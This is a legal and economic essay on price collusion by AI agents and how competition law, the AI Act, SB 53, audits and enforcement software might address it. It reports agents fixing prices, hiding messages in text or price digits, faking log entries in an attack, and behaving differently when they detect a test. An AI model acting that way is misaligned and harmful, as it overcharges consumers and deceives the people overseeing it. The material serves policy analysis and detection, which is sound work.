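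The two companies agreed not to undercut each other unless another seller was cheaper. Trod already used repricing software. GB eye adjusted its prices by hand for a few weeks, found this too laborious and bought a program of its own. The two programs worked differently:

- GB eye's program normally priced 25 pence below the cheapest competitor. GB eye added a rule that matched Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest.
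- Trod's program also undercut competitors automatically. Trod put GB eye on its "ignore list", which exempted a chosen seller from the undercutting rule.

If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody else was cheaper, GB eye charged £3.99 too. If a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye could undercut both at £3.50 without breaking the arrangement, so customers still got some competition. On the day GB eye switched its program on, an employee reported that its prices matched Trod's on 99 per cent of its listings.

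Even with the software, the two companies still had to email each other when prices slipped, to find out whether somebody had cheated or a setting had failed. In September 2012 Trod told GB eye that GB eye's software seemed to be broken, and that Trod had therefore taken GB eye off its ignore list until the software was repaired. Trod was punishing GB eye as a cartel punishes a member for cheating, although the cause may have been a bug.

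Those emails made the case easy to prove. The settings alone would have been more ambiguous, because a small shop might decide on its own not to start a price war with its supplier. The CMA found an agreement "and/or" a concerted practice, because the law doesn't require it to choose between them. It fined Trod £163,371 after a 20 per cent reduction for settling, according to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames*. GB eye paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

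The CMA also considered investigating the company that had helped GB eye configure its software, but decided it wasn't a priority. In its summary for businesses, *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing*, the CMA warns that software suppliers may break the law if they help clients carry out price-fixing agreements.

Two LLM agents could have done all of this, including writing the emails about faults. An investigator with the logs would then have much the same evidence, except that no employee would have written it.

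### The Commission's guidelines

In 2023, the European Commission revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors and added advice on algorithms. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads Article 101, but they don't bind the courts. They start from two principles. The first, as summarised by the law firm Mills & Reeve, is that a pricing practice that is illegal offline will very probably be illegal online. The second is that a firm can't escape liability by pointing out that an algorithm set its prices. The Commission compares the algorithm to an employee or an outside consultant who works under the firm's direction or control.

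A pricing rule in a shared tool is likely to break Article 101 even if the firms never explicitly agreed to align their prices. One of the Commission's examples is a rule to charge 5 per cent more than the lowest price on a platform. Such rules can do harm quickly, because if two sellers take turns charging 5 per cent more than each other, the price more than doubles after 15 changes.

The Commission's other example is a rule to charge 5 per cent less than a particular competitor. The likely objection is that firms sharing a tool can learn from the rule what the others will do, even though the rule itself looks like ordinary competition. A firm that chose the same rule independently and kept it private would not give its competitors this information.

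Feeding public data into pricing software is legal. But if competitors supply confidential data to the same company's pricing tool, this could amount to collusion. A firm that supplies the data may be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that the tool's owner would pass the data to its competitors, and accepted that risk. A firm that receives such data is liable if it knew of the anticompetitive aim and meant to contribute to it.

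In *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), the law firm Van Bael & Bellis points out a gap in this test. Customers of a pricing tool may not know which of their competitors also use it, or what the tool does with the data. The firm remarks that knowing less may be the best way to reduce legal risk, though a careful customer would want to know these things before buying.

The same reasoning applies to a rented language model. If two shops' agents run on the same model and read posted prices, they are using public data. The legal position would change if the supplier used one shop's confidential prompts or sales figures to improve the prices it recommended to the other.

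Public statements can also carry legal risk. A company that announces what it may charge in future doesn't commit itself to anything, and may only be signalling to competitors. Displaying current prices, as a petrol station does, helps customers compare. An agent that posts its current offers on a public board is doing something similar, but if it adds "prices should go up next week", it is closer to the company announcing future prices.

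The guidelines are least detailed on agents that learn to coordinate by themselves. As the law firm Van Bael & Bellis notes, the Commission warns that firms could be liable if their tools use unlawful communication strategies with other tools, but it doesn't explain what those strategies would be. The law firm adds that higher prices alone wouldn't be enough to establish liability.

### A message that only the agent reads

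Suppose a shop gives its agent an email account for dealing with suppliers. A rival's agent writes to it: "I am going to 2.15 tomorrow and hope you will too." No employee opens the message, but the shop's agent reads it and charges 2.15 the next day.

Under *Eturas*, sending a message doesn't prove that the recipient knew of it, and an agency could defend itself by proving that it hadn't looked. The shop could likewise argue that its staff didn't look. But the agencies' defence was that nobody had read the message, whereas the shop's agent read it and may have acted on it. The Court of Justice didn't have to decide whether a firm is treated as knowing what its program has read.

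A court could treat the agent in three ways:

1. As an employee. The court has long held that a company answers for staff who are authorised to act for it, even if its managers know nothing. The shop would then be treated as having read the message.
2. As an outside contractor. In *VM Remonts* (2016), one consultant had prepared competing bids to supply food to Latvian schools, using one bidder's prices to work out the others'. The court held that a bidder is liable if it directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk.
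3. As a tool, like the mailbox itself. Only what people at the shop knew would then count, and the shop would probably escape unless other evidence showed that they knew.

The Commission's guidelines point to the first two, which are also more persuasive because otherwise a firm could safely join any cartel by having software read its messages. The third is supported by the presumption of innocence, which mattered a great deal in *Eturas*, and a court may hesitate to fine a firm for knowledge that no person had. Even if a court found an infringement, EU law allows the Commission to impose a fine only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission could still order a shop that was not at fault to stop the infringement.

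Negligence would depend on what the shop could have expected, which is similar to the contractor test. Several published experiments have found that agents with a chat channel fixed prices, so a shop that now lets its agent write freely to competitors can hardly call the same result unforeseeable. A shop whose agent can write only to two suppliers has a better case that it could not have expected price fixing.

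If a court did attribute the agent's knowledge to the shop, the shop could still rely on the defences from *Eturas*. The agent could reject any proposal about prices and alert an employee, who could object or report it. It is uncertain whether the agent's own refusal would count as the shop distancing itself, because the Commission says this depends on how the other participants understand the firm's intentions, and here the other participant is also a program. It would be safer for a person to send the objection.

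The shop could also rely on its price records. If its agent received the message but systematically charged less than 2.15, that would be good evidence that the message had no effect. This defence suits a shop whose agent received the message without replying. It wouldn't help the owner of an agent like GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a minimum price in the vending-machine contest and then undercut it. If the agents' messages count as the firms' own, the firms have agreed to fix prices, and charging less than the agreed price is no defence.

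### Investigations in Brussels

In July 2025 a deputy director-general of the European Commission's competition department said that several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing were under way, according to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*. The official did not name any companies or sectors, according to Freshfields' *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels*.

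In March 2026 another senior official, McCallum, told a conference in Washington that a "large-scale exercise" on pricing algorithms had found what looked like red flags. According to MLex, McCallum thinks EU law can deal with algorithmic collusion because enforcers don't have to prove an agreement. That is correct, but they still have to prove a concerted practice, and an odd pattern of prices won't prove one if the wood-pulp producers' defence explains it. Screening can help the Commission decide where to look for messages or shared data.

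The Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, has gone further, speaking of agents that collude on their own initiative. According to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*, he said this risk calls for "serious reflections" from enforcers, but his warning does not set out a legal theory.

National authorities can also act before anyone has raised a price. Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities* reports that in 2026 an accountancy firm stopped rolling out an AI tool after Denmark's competition authority warned that the tool would lead to an exchange of sensitive information.

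### What the CMA calls illegal

In its March 2026 statement, the CMA calls only one of Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios "unambiguously illegal", the first, in which people agree to collude and use software to do it. Coordination through a common supplier or through predictable algorithms may be illegal, depending on the facts. The CMA leaves open whether the law prohibits coordination that systems learn by themselves.

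Its advice on shared software is stricter than a literal reading of the scenarios suggests. A firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect that a price recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it directly. Suppliers are also at risk if they use each client's confidential data to advise its rivals. A shop therefore has a reason to find out where its agent's advice comes from.

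The CMA also suggests that firms using LLMs test how their agents respond to different wording, and explicitly ban collusion in the prompt. The first suggestion fits the finding by Fish and colleagues that harmless changes in wording can affect prices. The ban is a more doubtful safeguard, because it stopped GPT-5-mini from colluding in one experiment, but agents built on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude despite it. A firm that adds a ban without testing its effect may have little protection against high prices, though the ban would be some evidence that the firm didn't want them.

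The CMA screens markets for algorithmic collusion and pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. Its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. The reward and the leniency policy work when somebody knows about the scheme. If two agents reach a high price just by watching each other, there may be no one who could report it or confess.

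### Market investigations

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies if features of that market harm competition, without finding that any firm broke the law. The CMA notes that it can use this power to deal with coordination without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit.

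Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, did this in the British cement industry. In 2014, without having to prove a cartel, it concluded that the three largest producers were coordinating. It ordered one of them to sell a cement plant so that a new competitor could enter the market. It also restricted the publication of recent sales data and stopped producers from sending customers general letters announcing price rises, because these had helped the producers follow each other's plans.

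Similar remedies could suit pricing agents. The CMA might delay the data that sellers receive about each other's prices, or limit how often agents can change prices. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion weakened when one of two agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, which supports delaying the data. But customers also use posted prices to compare sellers, so a remedy that hid prices from everyone could make competition worse. The CMA would have to restrict sellers' automated access to prices while keeping them visible to customers.

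A market investigation doesn't lead to fines for past conduct, and customers claiming compensation can't use it as proof that firms broke the law. The statutory time limit is normally 18 months, and sellers may have changed their models several times by the end. A remedy that controls what data agents receive would be more likely to keep working after such changes than one written for a particular model.

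The European Commission has no equally general power. It can hold an inquiry into a sector and demand information, but it can impose a remedy under Article 101 only if it finds an infringement or if firms offer commitments to settle its concerns.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly as a product. It doesn't mention collusion between AI systems or change competition law. But it requires the national authorities that supervise AI systems to report each year to the Commission and to competition authorities anything they find that may matter for competition law.

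The EU AI Act's strictest rules for systems on sale apply to "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, or pricing life or health insurance for individuals. A high-risk system must keep logs automatically and allow people to oversee it, and both would help an investigator. An agent that prices drinks or posters isn't high-risk, so its owner doesn't have these duties.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most agents. It classes the most powerful of these as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

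The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. The Act does not name this problem, but the code lists "colluding" with other AI models or systems among the tendencies that providers should consider when they look for sources of systemic risk. The next item is miscoordination or conflict with other AI systems, so the code covers all three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe.

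Collusion is only a possible source of risk in this scheme. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Agents that break into a company's systems together could contribute to cyberattacks, and a checking agent that hides another agent's misconduct could contribute to loss of control. Price fixing by shops' agents matches none of the four, so a provider would have to consider it only if the provider thought the effect could be large enough to count as systemic.

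The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Collusion that adds a few cents to the price of millions of purchases doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, even if the total overcharge is large.

The more basic problem is that each provider has these duties only for its own model. A provider can test how copies of its model behave together, and the code's mention of collusion gives it a reason to, but it may still miss what happens when its model interacts with another company's. In Lee's markets, two Claude and two Gemini sellers together captured more of the extra profit available from collusion than four sellers running on either model alone. Neither Anthropic nor Google would have seen that result by testing only its own model.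 The shops that create such a mixture have no duty under the Act to test it unless their use is high-risk. Lee also used the companies' cheapest models, and a small model may not meet the threshold for systemic risk.

The Act also generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so the provider's duties for that model might apply. If such an attack harmed a European company, the Act could therefore cover only a few of the agents, even though they all worked together.

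## Forms of collusion that existing law may miss

Legislators wrote competition law for firms run by people, who can talk to each other, make agreements and pay fines. The table applies competition law and some related laws to eight kinds of conduct by agents that no person told to collude.

| What the agents do | Does the law cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take price advice from a vendor that pools rivals' confidential data | Usually yes | The firms share data through the vendor, and can find out that they do |
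| Agree on prices with rivals' agents in a chat that the owners never read | Possibly | It is unsettled whether the messages count as the owners' agreement |
| Hide such messages in ordinary text or in the digits of a price | Possibly | The same doubt applies, and someone has to find and decode the messages |
| Manipulate the price of a share or commodity | Possibly | Important United States rules require intent; the main European Union rule doesn't |
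| Run on the same model as rivals' agents, without sharing data | No | Buying the same product is not an agreement |
| Keep prices high by watching and answering rivals' prices | Mostly no | Tacit collusion involves no agreement |
| Steer shopping agents to worse products, with platform and sellers acting separately | Not as collusion | The platform and the sellers agree on nothing |
| Break the rules of the one company that runs them | Not under competition law, and rarely under AI safety laws | A company can't conspire with itself |

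### Agents that work for rivals

Pooling confidential data is the clearest case for liability, although American courts have mostly ruled only on whether lawsuits over it may go ahead. Customers have a good defence if a vendor supplies them all with the same model but keeps their data separate. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, quotes a 2017 note in which the Justice Department said that firms which independently adopt the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable, even if their prices become more interdependent.

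Harrington thinks the same of programs that learn on their own to keep prices high. The managers adopted the programs separately and didn't foresee the result, so they had no mutual understanding. He also considers whether the programs themselves could have one. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for matching symbols. Searle concluded that following rules is not the same as understanding. On that view, two programs can coordinate their prices without a meeting of minds. Other philosophers dispute Searle's conclusion, but Harrington doubts that even a good reply to it would persuade a court.

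*Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) describes a similar gap in Article 101 of the EU treaty, where self-learning algorithms may coordinate prices without human input or an explicit agreement. New York's rent law and the UK's market investigations narrow the gap, but neither would let an authority fine an ordinary shop for such coordination.

The analysis changes if agents message each other. Harrington assumes that his programs receive only ordinary market data, and writes that programs coordinating through arbitrary messages would not comply with the Sherman Act. This doesn't settle whose agreement the messages would prove if no manager had read them.

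A case against the owners is even harder to make when agents hide their messages in ordinary text, such as remarks about the weather. An owner who reads all of that text and sees no plan in it has not accepted one.

The investigator also has to prove that a code exists. Suppose the last digit of one shop's price correctly predicts, in 20 weeks out of 30, whether its rival will raise, hold or cut its own price. If the three moves are equally likely, random guessing would do this well about once in 5,000 tries. But an investigator who tried 5,000 possible codes on innocent shops would expect to find about one that fits as well. To be convincing, the code would also have to work on prices from other weeks.

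### Platforms and sellers that exploit shopping agents

Some agents buy products for customers, and their choices can be easy to influence. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that in one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77 per cent of the time.

Affonso simulated a shopping platform with six sellers of different quality. The platform chose how much weight to give quality and sellers' payments when ranking products. Each seller chose how much to pay and how heavily to use keywords and other tricks that sway language models in its product description. The platform and sellers learned through Q-learning. The shopping agent was a formula with biases based on studies of LLMs, so no LLM took part. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

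| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (honest ranking and descriptions) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects added up, customers would lose 17.4 per cent (a 27.0 per cent loss from the platform minus a 9.6 per cent gain from the sellers). They lost more than twice that. The combined effect looks large in this comparison partly because the sellers, acting alone, helped customers. The sellers' learning added about 10 percentage points to the loss that the platform caused alone.

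Whether the sellers' tricks harmed customers depended largely on how the platform set its ranking. When it ranked by quality, the tricks helped customers, because better sellers could afford to spend more on their descriptions. The sellers' learning still helped when payments made up two thirds of the ranking, but it cut consumer surplus by 69 per cent when the ranking depended only on payments.

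Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the market. Unusually for collusion, the two sides don't compete with each other, communicate or respond to each other's strategies, and neither needs to threaten the other because neither is tempted to stop. Competition law therefore has no agreement to prohibit. The wide definition of collusion requires that the conduct works only because each party takes part. Even that definition fits only the extra loss, since the platform did considerable damage by itself.

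Consumer law may help more. EU law already requires traders that show search results to tell consumers when someone has paid for a higher place. But a label may do little to offset an agent's bias. In Affonso's formula, a "sponsored" label lowers a product's appeal by 0.35, while first place in the list raises it by 1.30. Correcting the agent is more promising. When Affonso replaced it with one that looked only at quality and price, the extra loss from combining the two strategies fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. A company that sells shopping agents to customers has more reason to make that correction than a platform that supplies its own, so Affonso suggests rules that stop a company from controlling the marketplace, the ranking and the agent together.

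### Trading agents and the intent to manipulate

Agents could also collude on a stock exchange. Bloomberg Law's *Wharton Experiment Finds ‘Dumb’ AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025) reports simulations in which relatively simple trading bots formed price-fixing cartels without explicit instructions.

Several United States rules against market manipulation depend on what a trader meant to do. The law against spoofing, for example, prohibits placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades on it. A spoofer places large orders to buy so that others raise their prices, sells to them, and cancels the buy orders. Traders routinely cancel orders for honest reasons, so only intent distinguishes spoofing from ordinary trading.

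In the first criminal case under that law, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in 2015. He had used software to place and cancel his orders, and prosecutors proved his intent partly through the programmer's testimony about what Coscia had asked him to build. If a trading agent learned to spoof on its own after its owner told it to make money, there would be no such request for anyone to testify about.

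The owner might still be liable for recklessness. A rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures trading, covers reckless as well as deliberate deception. A firm would have a weak defense if it saw its agent cancel nearly all its large orders just after trading in the opposite direction and left the agent running.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended these effects, although a trader can defend itself by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. Regulators could therefore act against spoofing by an agent more easily under EU law than under US law.

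Neither market manipulation law nor cartel law deals easily with agents that hold back from trading. Suppose two trading agents both know that a share is too cheap, and each buys slowly so as not to push up the price for the other. They place no false orders and send no messages. Other investors trade at a worse price for longer, but the agents' conduct would be hard to call manipulation, and without an agreement they are not a cartel either.

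### Agents inside one company

In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court overturned a jury's verdict that the steel company Copperweld had conspired with its own subsidiary to keep a new competitor out of the market. The Court held that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns cannot conspire with each other under Section 1, because they are a single enterprise with the same interests. The same reasoning covers employees who coordinate their work within one firm.

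Two agents that work for one company are therefore outside Section 1, even if one writes bad code and the other approves it. The court's reasoning fits them badly, since agents that get around their company's rules hardly share its interests. But the result is sensible because the company is the victim and can switch the agents off, and their conduct doesn't affect competition between firms.

The rule protects only a real single enterprise. In *American Needle* (2010), the Supreme Court held that American football teams were still separate firms when they licensed their trademarks through a joint company. A marketplace that ran pricing agents for 1,000 shops on its own servers would not turn the shops into one enterprise.

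When agents inside one company endanger the public, an AI safety law might apply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

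Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars in damage.

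A company whose checking agent approves bad code has no duties under SB 53, because it uses a model rather than developing one. A large developer has to report the same behaviour among its own agents only if it involves deception and suggests a risk of catastrophe. The definition of a reportable incident also describes the behaviour of a single model, so if one agent leaves a fault out of its report and another doesn't check, it may be unclear whether either has deceived anybody.

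The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to meeting the definition, because some agents faked entries in their records. But it began during a test, and lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skills is designed to provoke deception. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concentrates on large developers and catastrophic harm, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly require developers to plan and disclose, and neither prohibits agents from colluding.

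### Should machines face a stricter rule than people?

Some lawyers and economists think existing competition law can deal with collusion among agents, a view that *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* sets out and then rejects. They argue that courts have adapted to new kinds of evidence before, and can infer coordination from market structure and price movements. They also argue that, because a manager may lawfully follow a competitor's price rise, a rule that stops a program from doing so would hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

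The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove, not because it is harmless. If agents can do it easily, that justification disappears. The argument is good, but it depends on agents being better than people at tacit collusion in real markets, and the evidence for LLM agents still comes from simulations.

Harrington gives a reason to treat programs differently from human managers that doesn't depend on the programs' skill. A court can rerun a program with a lower rival price and see how it responds, but it can't test whether a manager would have punished a rival's price cut. This is a reason to test programs that set prices, but not to punish their owners more harshly than other firms.

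### Banning programs that punish price cuts

Harrington proposes banning pricing programs with properties that support collusion, whether or not their owners agreed to anything. The main property he would ban is the scheme of reward and punishment that economists use to define collusion. An authority could look for this scheme in a program's code. If the code is too complex to read, the authority could feed the program sets of market data that differ only in rivals' past prices and compare its responses.

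Honest programs also react to rivals' prices, so Harrington doesn't want to ban every reaction. He suggests simulating many markets, finding properties that are common when prices end up high and rare when they are competitive, and then checking that a ban on those properties lowers prices without distorting competition. A useful measure is the likelihood ratio:

probability of banning a collusive program / probability of banning a competitive one

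Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of collusive programs and wrongly catches 5 per cent of competitive ones, a ratio of 18. If 50 of 1,000 programs are collusive, the test catches 45 of them and about 48 of the competitive ones. Even with this high ratio, about half of the banned programs would be competitive. The authority would need a better test, or would have to use this one only where it already had reason to suspect collusion.

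Harrington thinks the FTC could bring such cases under Section 5, which doesn't require an agreement. He also expects few conflicts with honest uses of pricing software, such as estimating demand or adjusting quickly to changes in stock, because these don't require a firm to influence its rivals' future prices.

Harrington's proposal suits LLM agents less well than the programs he had in mind. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Tran and Yu, few LLM agents punished a price cut enough to deter it. Most of them would pass a test meant to detect retaliation, although customers could still be paying too much.

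### Measuring a seller's regret

An audit can avoid that problem by comparing what a seller earned with what it could have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) starts from the idea that a seller isn't colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market it faces. The auditor looks at one seller at a time and needs no access to its software.

The audit uses a measure called calibrated regret. The auditor groups the rounds by the price the seller charged, calculates how much more the seller could have earned in each group by charging a different price, and averages the results. In the pricing market used by Fish and colleagues, two sellers at the monopoly price of 1.92 each earn about 34 per period. Either could have earned 41 by charging 1.66, so its regret is about 7. At the competitive price, regret is zero.

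A simpler test, which compares the seller's profit with the profit from the best single price, isn't enough. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller manipulates a rival's learning program into keeping prices high much of the time. Both sellers gain, and both would pass the simpler test.

Hartline and colleagues also made the audit more practical. The original version worked only if a seller charged every possible price at least occasionally, which sellers don't want to do. The revised version accounts for untried prices by calculating the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller passes if that figure is low.

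The audit's weakness is that the auditor may not know what a product costs to make. Under the demand formula, a seller with a cost of 1 that charges the monopoly price of 1.92 looks exactly like a competitive seller with a cost of about 1.53. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning programs, whose high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew the cost fairly precisely but passed when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. They conclude that a regulator would have to investigate which costs are reasonable in each market, which makes the audit slower and easier to dispute.

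Moderate collusion is also hard to detect this way. GPT-4 agents under one prompt charged an average price of 1.69. At that price, each seller earns about 30 per period when it could have earned about 32. Random variation in real sales data could easily hide a gap that small. Some sellers that overprice by mistake, as Lee's GPT agents did, would also fail the audit. But the audit could treat people and machines alike, since it needs only data on prices and sales.

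### Certifying agents before they set prices

The ICML position paper proposes requiring firms to prove that an agent behaves competitively before they let it make market decisions. The test would measure the agent's prices and profits, not its reasoning. Agents would have to charge close to the competitive price, because low profits can also result from charging far too much. In the paper's experiments, telling a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 while profits fell. Similar prompts worked better on GPT-5.4.

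Examiners would keep the test questions off the internet and replace them often. They would pair each agent with copies of itself and with other programs, some collusive and some competitive. A certificate would apply to a fixed prompt template, and a firm that added instructions or retrained the model would lose the certificate.

An agent might behave well only while it is being tested. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when they detected a test. The comparison is fair, since Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a neutrally described secret channel only when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator. Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal this change in behaviour, just as it didn't reveal whether the researchers had pushed the DeepSeek agents towards collusion or competition. The researchers suggest that examiners measure a model's internal activity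 to detect whether it recognises a test, but they don't show that this would work for certification.

Certification would also be expensive if every change to a prompt required a new test. A broad certificate for a whole model would cost less, but it might not hold for every prompt, because Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes in a prompt's wording can change prices.

### Limiting the data that sellers share

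Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for the government's case against RealPage, because prices fell when one of two agents lost access to its rival's past prices. But sellers usually publish their prices, and the RealPage settlement restricts only confidential data, so the experiment supports a stricter limit than the one in the settlement. The experiment also restricted only one seller's access, whereas a general rule would apply to every seller.

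The researchers found that agents with different degrees of patience colluded less, so they also suggest that authorities reviewing a merger should check whether it would give competing sellers the same pricing goals.

### Enforcement outside the model

An agent that ignores a ban on collusion in its prompt faces no consequences. *Institutional AI* compares such a ban with enforcement by separate software, in a market where two firms can each make the same two products and could collude by dividing them up. The software follows a published rulebook. Every firm starts as "active", and the software can warn, fine and finally suspend it. The rulebook also sets out how a firm can return to good standing.

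After each round, a detector checks whether the firms change their output together, produce suspiciously similar amounts, or leave each product mostly to one firm. It applies fixed formulas and uses no LLM, so an agent's arguments can't change its findings. A second program imposes the penalties that the rulebook allows and records them in a log whose existing entries can't be changed. Fines are 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and a suspended firm must stop production for several rounds. Both agents see their status in the next prompt.

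The design follows a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ gain from colluding

Here p is the probability that the software penalises collusion, and S is the expected size of the penalty. In the earlier example of two firms that divide two products, each firm's profit rises from about 722 to 900, a gain of 178. Suppose the software catches them half the time. A fine of 35 per cent costs each firm 315 when it is caught, or about 158 on average, which is less than the gain and so too little to deter them. A fine of 75 per cent costs 675, or about 338 on average, which is enough to deter them.

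The researchers ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more concentrated the market for each product became, than under competition.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
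| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six combinations of models, whereas the ban raised it for GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60. But enforcement didn't eliminate collusion, since no run scored 0. The software acted against rule-breaking in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the detector and the researchers' score used much the same measures. Agents that learned to stay just below the detector's thresholds would score well even if they had found another way to keep prices high. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds make this more likely. Profits also fell, but part of the drop came from the fines themselves.

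Fines had much less effect in the ICML paper's pricing market, where a copy of the same LLM acted as a "warden" and decided on the fines. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. Those fines came to a few per cent of profits, compared with at least 35 per cent of a round's profit in *Institutional AI*, which may explain the difference. The markets and models also differed, so researchers would need to test large, automatic fines in a pricing market to find out.

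Someone must also have the power to fine every seller. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace could enforce a rulebook on its own site, but it may not want to. In Fish and colleagues' market, a marketplace that takes a fixed share of sellers' revenue would earn about 6 per cent more at a price of 1.69 than at the competitive price. No marketplace oversees shops that sell from their own websites, so a public authority would have to run the enforcement software itself or require sellers to join a scheme that does.
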